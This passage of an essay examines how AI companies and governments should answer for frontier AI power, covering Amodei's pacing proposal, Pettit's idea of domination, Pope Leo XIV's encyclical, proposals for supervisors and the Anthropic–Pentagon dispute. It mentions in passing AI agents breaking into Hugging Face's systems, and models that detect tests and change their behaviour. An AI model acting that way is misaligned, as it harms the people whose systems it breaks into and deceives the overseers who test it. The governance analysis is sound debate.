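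Altman went furthest, agreeing that the industry needed to pace frontier development and saying that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He said that shifting attention to safety would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Altman would not wait for Congress to act and was careful to distinguish pacing from stopping.

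Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, that would oblige him to stop, since nobody can reduce the risk to zero. Amodei makes the more defensible claim that the right choices can make the risks very small, though by Hubinger's estimate the risks are still far from that level.

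The US government had been less receptive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, four days before Amodei's essay, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Amodei also fears China pulling ahead, but thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

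### The race to the top

In the November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster like the one Häggström's taxi driver faces. The chance that a model escapes control depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. People deciding whether to build AI therefore also have to consider how to build it.

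Amodei calls his strategy for influencing other companies the "Race to the Top". Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

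Amodei admits that a company at the front does more to raise other companies' safety standards, but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. If the best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent from second place. A leader who takes that seriously should at least ask how much influence the company would lose by falling a little behind, and how much that would ease the pressure on everyone else.

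Mowshowitz points out that the whole position depends on the belief that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If aligning superintelligence needs a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made, a well-run company could do everything right and still lose control. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

### Weber and dirty hands

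The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of this sort of reasoning in "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919. He distinguished two ways of being moral in politics. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the outcome to God, and if a good act turns out badly, blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of their actions, and takes other people's ordinary failings into account.

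A researcher who resigns because the work is wrong, whatever happens next, acts from conviction, whereas Amodei argues from responsibility for consequences. He thinks that refusing to build would keep his own conscience clear but harm everyone else if it left AI to worse builders. By the same reasoning, he is also responsible for the foreseeable side effects of taking part, including a faster race.

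Weber did not think responsibility excused everything. He warned that no ethics can say when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. He also found it moving when a mature person who has weighed the consequences finally says, with Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." A builder who follows Weber should therefore be able to imagine taking such a stand.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer took up the problem in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). He imagined a politician whose police have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The politician believes torture is always wrong but orders it anyway. Walzer thought this could be the right decision and the politician would still be guilty of a wrong. Most utilitarians would say that if the order was right, there is nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer replied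 that we want leaders who do feel guilty, because those who don't will give such orders too easily.

Walzer was dissatisfied with Weber's politician, who suffers for his acts only inwardly. Walzer preferred some public penalty, but conceded that there is nobody to impose one for most political wrongs.

If exposing people to danger without their consent wrongs them, then a careful AI builder might be right to build and still owe something to everyone put at risk. The comparison with Walzer's politician is uncomfortable for the builders in two ways. The politician did not plant the bombs, whereas the AI companies helped create the race they describe as an emergency. And instead of suffering for their choice, the builders have become very rich. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), asks whether billions of dollars change whether building is right.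 He says he is unsure whether it can be right to build under these circumstances, but he is sure that anyone who does has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances. That would include pressing for laws that make it safe for everyone to slow down, so it matters what the companies ask of lawmakers.

### Whether the warnings serve the company

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says, but points out that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic. The company was winning the race when he suggested slowing it, and it already followed the testing and auditing practices that he wanted governments to impose on everyone. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. (Altman, according to Olson, used the occasion to announce that OpenAI would not go public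 that year.)

A proposal can be good even if it benefits whoever makes it, just as hygiene inspections are worthwhile even though clean restaurants gain from them. Karpf himself calls the proposals potentially good ideas. His suspicion is more useful for examining the details. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, but if every company slows by the same amount, the leaders also stay in front.

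Karpf's best point is about who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can fine the bank. Karpf argues that if the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people invested in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

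These are good reasons to make the scheme compulsory and fund it independently, and Amodei has asked for it to be compulsory. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring a qualified third party to test the most powerful models and letting the government block a release, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. So Karpf overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself.

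Olson instead complains that the remedy is too small for the danger. She argues that if Amodei agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's work on AI that builds its own successors. She thinks the company could prosper by helping businesses use the models it already has. As a precedent, she cites the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments. Within a year, scientists had met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safeguards under which most of the work could resume. This is closer to pacing than to a permanent ban. But the biologists stopped the dangerous experiments before working out the rules, which Amodei has not offered to do.

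### Lobbying and the leaked bill

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complained in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. As Axios reports, his example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI pointed to safeguards it was developing before any government required them, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That doesn't answer Bores's complaint, since a company can drop a voluntary policy far more easily than it can ignore a law.

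Anthropic's record is more mixed. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, and Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. But in October 2026 a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

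Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft only put ideas the company had been advocating for months into legislative language, and did not include everything it wanted. He said some ideas, such as pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded, arguing that lawmakers treat a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants, so a weak one lowers the bar for everybody.

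In November Amodei took a firmer position. He wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits for the harm they cause. Perhaps the criticism changed his mind, or perhaps the October draft had been a starting point for negotiation. Lobbying that contradicts a warning does not make the warning false, but a bill is better evidence than an essay of what the company is prepared to accept.

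### The abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

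The argument is consistent with an ethic of responsibility, but it came at an awkward time. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That assurance depends on the company's own judgement when stopping would be extremely expensive, whereas the older policy tied a pause to tests the company had described in advance. Setting conditions beforehand is useful because people find it hard to judge fairly when so much money depends on the answer. The September promise of embedded evaluators partly makes up for the loss of those conditions, since outsiders might notice a danger that the company would prefer to overlook, but it does not commit Anthropic to act on what they find.

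The change was one of three complaints behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the other two were that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates and several moral philosophers.

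In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company still aims to show that careful building can succeed commercially. Its prospectus had warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Defenders can point out that the company did not call any rival safer in that warning. But a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe, if it reaches the dangerous systems first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows see Anthropic that way.

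The signatories do not agree about pace. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he is very unlikely to have signed because Anthropic is moving too quickly. Soares, who also signed, wants superintelligence stopped. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they were united by alarm at a company that mistakes its own dominance for the common good. Slowing down would address that objection only if someone other than Anthropic set the pace, and Amodei's proposed legislation would at least begin to arrange that.

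## The view that they must share the power and answer for it

Some critics think that the power holders' first duty is to accept checks on their power, and that using it well comes second. They reason that if the problem is one company setting the pace for everyone, putting a more careful company in charge won't solve it. Even a company with a perfect safety record could fail in this first duty if the people affected by its decisions had no way to object to them.

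### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). He rejects the common view that you are free as long as nobody interferes with you. He asks us to consider a slave whose kind master gives no orders and lets him spend each day as he likes. On the common view, the slave is free. Pettit thinks he isn't, because the master could change his mind tomorrow, and the slave has to keep him in a good mood just in case.

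Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere in your life at will and that you cannot contest. Not all interference is domination. Ulysses' sailors did not dominate him when they kept him tied to the mast despite his begging, because they were following his own earlier orders. Pettit thinks a government likewise does not dominate citizens by taxing them if they have real control over it. His remedy is therefore to give people some control over the power they live under, not necessarily to reduce that power.

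A chief executive who personally decides which tests a model must pass before release may decide wisely every time, but everyone a bad decision could hurt still depends on that person staying wise. A promise helps them little if the executive can take it back. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It may have had good reasons, but the public had no way to contest them.

The comparison with slavery is loose in places. Unlike slaves, who could not choose another master, customers can switch to another AI company. This gives them some protection, but switching protects nobody from a catastrophe that a company causes. Pettit also counts only interference that is more or less deliberate, so a company that accidentally lost control of a model would not have dominated its victims by doing so. But it would have deliberately taken the risk, and the victims could not have contested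 that decision.

Critics of Pettit, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, a slave with a kind master might be nearly free if the master's kindness were certain enough. Even by that standard, an AI company would be an unreliable master, because its board can replace its leaders, its investors want growth, and a rival's success can change its plans within weeks.

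### What Leo XIV teaches about power

Pope Leo XIV reached a similar conclusion from Catholic teaching in his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. He presented it as continuing the work of Leo XIII, who wrote about industrial capitalism in 1891. He objected that a few private companies were making decisions about AI on everyone's behalf, though he named none of them.

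In paragraph 107, on aligning AI with human values, Leo writes that making AI more moral "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He writes that people must also be able to discuss openly which values AI systems follow, and to judge those values by common standards of justice. Otherwise, whoever controls AI will decide what counts as moral for everyone else, and those choices will become "the invisible infrastructure of these systems".

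Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave is an example. Someone in Manila who asks Claude whether to move a dying parent into a hospice will get an answer shaped by a text that a company in San Francisco wrote. Even if the text is wise and humane and the advice is excellent, Leo would want the people who receive that advice to have some say in the values behind it.

Leo also wants political involvement that can slow AI down when everything is accelerating, so that communities still have time to take part and ask questions. This is a kind of pacing, but communities would have the power to slow development, whereas Amodei's plan begins with what companies do voluntarily. Häggström's *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* singles out Leo's paragraph on this for praise.

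In 1931, Pius XI set out the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do well. A school can decide whether its pupils use a chatbot, but no school, and probably no single country, can deal with a model that anyone in the world can copy. Subsidiarity therefore supports local control over how people use AI and international control over its most dangerous forms.

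Leo's most striking demand is that AI be "disarmed". He has used the word to argue for human control over decisions about life, freedom and force, and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The word also seems to fit the companies, since disarmament is the usual remedy for an arms race. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) notes that the encyclical criticises a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance.

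Leo XIV became more specific about institutions on 30 October 2026, when he addressed AI researchers at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life co-sponsored the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo said that many of the ethical principles were already known and that the world lacked institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who attended, gives the English text in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). In it, Leo calls for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about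 AI and obtain remedies for harm.

In the same speech he opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because it might obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to "confront a faceless entity". If the law held a model responsible for harm, the people who trained and released it would be less accountable.

### What the encyclical leaves out

Transformer, a publication about AI, complained that parts of the encyclical read like a 2022 AI ethics paper, focused on algorithmic bias, water use and data sovereignty. Leo did not discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) or the catastrophes that leading scientists think it could cause. The Vatican had discussed both in its January 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova*.

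Häggström thinks the encyclical's worst flaw is its silence on misaligned superintelligence, because this implies that the danger is too remote to deserve attention. He traces the silence to paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and do not understand what they produce. Someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never rival us. Häggström also sees some tension between this paragraph and paragraph 98, where Leo grants that even the designers only partly understand how these systems work.

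A reader can accept everything in paragraph 99 and still be frightened. A virus can cause a pandemic without understanding anything. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the damage did not depend on whether the agents had any inner life.

The omission does not undermine the argument about domination, because people could object to a few companies controlling AI even if AI were perfectly safe. But sharing control helps only if people can control AI in the first place, and a world parliament that voted to build superintelligence could lose control of it just as a chief executive could. Leo's institutions would therefore need the expertise and authority to stop dangerous development, as well as the duty to make AI fair.

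Leo has since moved some way towards his critics. Dulle (2026) reports in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* that he said "we can't just sit back" on a flight home from France in September. In an October speech, he valued a reliable system above a very powerful one whose consequences "cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". But none of the speech's five points mentions extinction, and the second describes machines as tools, which seems to assume that someone controls them.

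Häggström adds that AI very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical, and that Claude is the most likely candidate. He relies on two short reports by outside writers. If the reports are right, one company's model helped write the church's teaching about companies' influence, which is close to what paragraph 107 warns against.

### Three questions for a laboratory

It is easy for a company to endorse accountability in general. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions that would make it commit itself in public:

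- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A full answer to each must name a person who has authority over the decision and will be available to explain it afterwards. It must also give the date the arrangement takes effect and a number outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Finally, the organisation must have used its power to stop, or tested it in front of independent observers, or else admit that it has done neither.

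Anthropic can answer part of the first question. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. That gives names and a date, but not the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. Both men were also executives of the company that would pay for a delay, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on going ahead. They also ask whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on. Kaplan defended dropping the pause commitment by arguing that stopping alone would help nobody, which suggests that a stop would not hold.

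On the second question, Anthropic can point to its embedded evaluators, whom Amodei has compared to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison fails because a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. Under Anthropic's plan, a training run could continue even after an evaluator published a warning.

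They would have all the laboratories pay supervisors from a common fund and give each supervisor the power to halt a few listed actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. Amodei would presumably reply that the power to stop a release belongs to government, which is why he has asked for a law. But Anthropic needs a contract with its evaluators anyway, and could now include a clause giving them that power. A company that bound itself alone might fall behind, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once enough laboratories have signed.

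To answer the third question, a company would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and its only review team needs six months to check each one. When the fourth model is ready, the team will have just finished checking the second. The company would also have to state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step. Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI would do something similar by law, but the proposal does not establish how far Anthropic's own checking has already fallen behind.

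Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could profit if the idea caught on. They are also clear that publication is only a start. Keeping excellent records of decisions doesn't reduce the power of the person who makes them. The contract and the law that they want to come next would give other people some control.

### How voluntary commitments measure up

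In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American courts' handling of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. Rost grades each one as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria. Among these criteria, legitimacy requires reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. Accountability requires that an independent body can find out what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Non-domination, which Rost takes from Pettit, requires that the people affected can effectively contest decisions.

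The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices that use AI, receives a "strong" rating for accountability. It examines evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order a recall. Sentencing software receives a "strained" rating on all three criteria. Defendants cannot inspect the program that helps determine their sentence, although anyone with statistical training could assess it if the maker disclosed how it worked.

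Rost says the laboratories' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six. An arrangement fails a criterion when it does not meet the core requirement and has no working mechanism for doing so. Under a voluntary policy, a hospital manager who fears a new model has nobody to appeal to before the company releases it, and no independent body can penalise the company for breaking its commitments. Such a policy seems unlikely to earn a good grade for accountability or non-domination, though it might do better on legitimacy if the company explained its reasons well.

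One person devised the criteria and gave all the grades, so the grades are best treated as a structured opinion. Rost also warns that six cases can't show why the arrangements for the most capable systems look weakest. Companies may have written weak commitments, which a legislature could fix, or the models' capability may itself defeat oversight. Recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour, so even an inspector with full access might reach the wrong conclusion.

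In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) explains why good company rules may not be enough. He says legitimacy depends on whether people believe that those in power hold it rightfully, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could lack it. His main precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board publishes its reasons and can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta's chief executive should have so much power over public speech. Abiri thinks the "constitutions" that AI companies write for their models have the same problem, because no political community wrote or authorised them.

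Abiri's test is easier to pass than Pettit's in one respect, because a popular company might pass it by persuading most people that it deserves its power. Pettit would say that those people, like a slave who approves of his master, are still dominated.

### Sharing control or sharing access

Zuckerberg also says he does not want a few people to control AI, but he would share it differently. Axios reports that in July 2026 he argued for giving as many people as possible what he calls "personal superintelligence", so that no small group of companies and governments could decide everyone's future. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed public oversight through a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. The body would test models before release, and its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding.

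There is a good republican argument for wide access, especially when people can download the model itself. Someone who runs a model on their own computers does not need its maker's goodwill, because the maker cannot cut them off or quietly change the model's values. A hospital in Kenya could adapt the model to local patients without asking a company in California. In the seventeenth century, James Harrington argued that a republic needed widespread ownership of land, because people who depend on a landlord for their living are hardly free to oppose him. Open models might give people a similar independence from AI companies.

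But people who have a copy of one model get no say over the next. Meta would still decide what to train, when to train it and whether to publish it, and Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it made open. Many people also lack the expensive computers needed to run a large model. Zuckerberg mainly offers to let more people use AI, which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished in "Democratising AI" (2023) from letting more people influence decisions about it.

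Wide access can also give more people unchecked power over others. A criminal with a model that is good at breaking into computers gains power over a hospital that the hospital cannot contest, and nobody can recall the model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answers that open models also give defenders better tools. That may be enough for software, which a hospital can sometimes repair within days, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

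Open release also makes supervision harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. The developer could still publish its decision records and checking times with each model. A public body, such as Hassabis's standards body, could also test a model before its weights were released, and allow release only if the danger was low. Wide access is therefore compatible with public oversight, as long as the oversight happens before release.

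### Supervisors who fail

An industry can capture the public oversight that is supposed to restrain it. American regulators let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both cases as warnings about their own proposal.

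An AI supervisor would be especially easy to capture because it would depend on the laboratory for access and on a small group of experts to interpret what it saw. Karpf worries that evaluators end up applying for jobs at the company they evaluate, and these experts could do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before anyone moves between supervising a laboratory and working for one. They would also make supervisors record each decision not to act, so that there is evidence of inaction. They expect these rules to reduce the dependence but not remove it.

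A supervisor captured by the companies it oversees could be worse than none if it made people feel safe. That risk is a good reason to insist that its power to stop them be tested, but not to let companies judge themselves, since they would have a conflict of interest from the start.

Legislation can also take years, while a new model takes months. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to New York's banks, which supervised one another before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found and could expel them, and statutes came later. AI companies could likewise begin by supervising one another under contract, but a company facing a very costly halt to its work might withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most powerful systems will eventually need a law.

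### When the government is the greater power

Handing control of AI to a government could make domination worse. Anthropic cannot arrest anyone, whereas a government with the best models could use them to watch and police a whole population. Pettit warns that a state strong enough to prevent private parties from dominating people may dominate them itself.

The US government tried to use its power arbitrarily when the Pentagon applied a supply-chain label to Anthropic, but Anthropic challenged the label in court and won. A Chinese company in the same position would have no independent court to turn to. The duty to share power is therefore a duty to share it with institutions that other people can challenge, and a leader who gave a dictator full control of a frontier model would not fulfill it.

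Even in a democracy, military uses of AI are hard to challenge because much about them is secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that governments be allowed to classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. Legislatures could refuse to fund programmes that do not keep such records. Voters would still not learn what the armed forces had decided, but their representatives would know that a decision had been made and could ask about it.

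Courts and elections also protect some people more than others. Even if Congress controlled American AI companies perfectly, a farmer in Nigeria would have no vote on a risk that could kill him. That is the best argument for the international institutions Leo wants, but nobody has yet built one with the necessary authority. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can publish warnings but cannot order a company to stop. In September 2026, it warned that stopping the OpenAI incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

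## The view that they should serve the voters, owners and nation they answer to

Most power holders already answer to somebody, as executives do to a company's owners and presidents do to voters. On this view, their duty is to carry out the mandate they were given, within the law, and a leader who sets it aside for the good of humanity is using a power that nobody gave them. Defenders also worry about unaccountable rulers, but they think a chief executive with strong moral convictions can easily become one.

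### Spending other people's money

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case that executives should serve their company's owners in "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", published in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 1970. He argued that an executive is the owners' employee. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending money that would otherwise reach shareholders as profit, customers as lower prices or workers as wages. In effect, the executive taxes those people and decides how to spend the proceeds. Friedman thought only governments should do this, because voters can control them. He also doubted that executives would do it well, since running a company doesn't teach them how to fight inflation.

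Suppose Alphabet delayed a model for six months at a cost of $5 billion because Hassabis thought it was unsafe, although no law required the delay. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds Alphabet shares would have helped pay for a safety policy she never voted for. Friedman would not object if the delay saved the company more than $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, because it would then be good business.

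He anticipated the reply that some problems are too urgent for slow political processes. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. The same objection could be made against those who want companies to pause voluntarily, since they often argue that legislation will come too late.

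### Elected officials and other people's consciences

The argument for officials is that elections give a government the authority to decide how much danger to accept in return for growth, or for staying ahead of China. That decision trades some people's interests against others'. The government also has access to intelligence that companies do not, and voters can remove it if it chooses badly. A chief executive who disagrees can vote, testify and campaign like anyone else.

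Executives' consciences also differ, so people who trust Amodei's may not trust the next chief executive's. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, and later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not the attack was wise, a businessman had decided if a country at war could carry it out.

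### What Washington and Beijing say they owe

The US government describes its duty mainly as winning the AI race. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, promises to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and export American AI to allies. It also tells agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling them, but it does not consider slowing AI development.

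The claim to speak for voters is weaker than it looks. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to the policy, recalls that when Congress would not stop the states from regulating AI, Trump tried to do it by executive order. The Future of Life Institute's poll found very little support for unregulated development. Officials may reasonably use their own judgement instead of following polls, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774, but then they can't also claim that the public demanded the race.

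China's government describes a wider duty when it addresses foreigners. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says AI should serve humanity's wellbeing and always stay under human control, and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. A Chinese action plan of July 2025 calls AI a potential international public good. China's domestic documents focus more on the state's interests. A 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to incite subversion. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, so the argument from elections gives those leaders no special authority to decide for them.

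### What Anthropic refused

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this view. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding to.

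In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of those records into a file on every citizen. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

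Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

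Amodei answered publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the terms. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei and Hegseth therefore both professed the principle that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint, but they disagreed about whether a supplier makes such a decision when it refuses certain terms.

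Other companies quickly took the work. OpenAI announced a deal within hours, and Amodei told his staff that its reported "safety layer" was "safety theater". Dispatches reports that Musk promised "patriotic" support and soon agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. Some of the rivals' staff disagreed with their employers. Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists a brief for Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, as well as briefs from retired officers, former judges and Catholic theologians.

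### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy and had given it no chance to respond first, though she accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the time Lin ruled, nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has it. The official who wrote that warning had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a contract.

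On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law, by two votes to one, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

The judges disagreed about whether a company must intend harm to count as a supply-chain risk. The law covers those who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean only controlling something skilfully, which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026),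 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier blacklisted.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The appeal decision left the California ruling in force, so Anthropic is protected from one of the two designations but not the other.

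### Defiance or a declined contract

On one reading, a private company defied democratic authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that the armed forces depend on. The best evidence for this reading comes from Emil Michael, the department's negotiator. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles might then have had to wait for the company's answer. Friedman's reply about urgency also applies here. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should update it, and a company should not do so through a contract.

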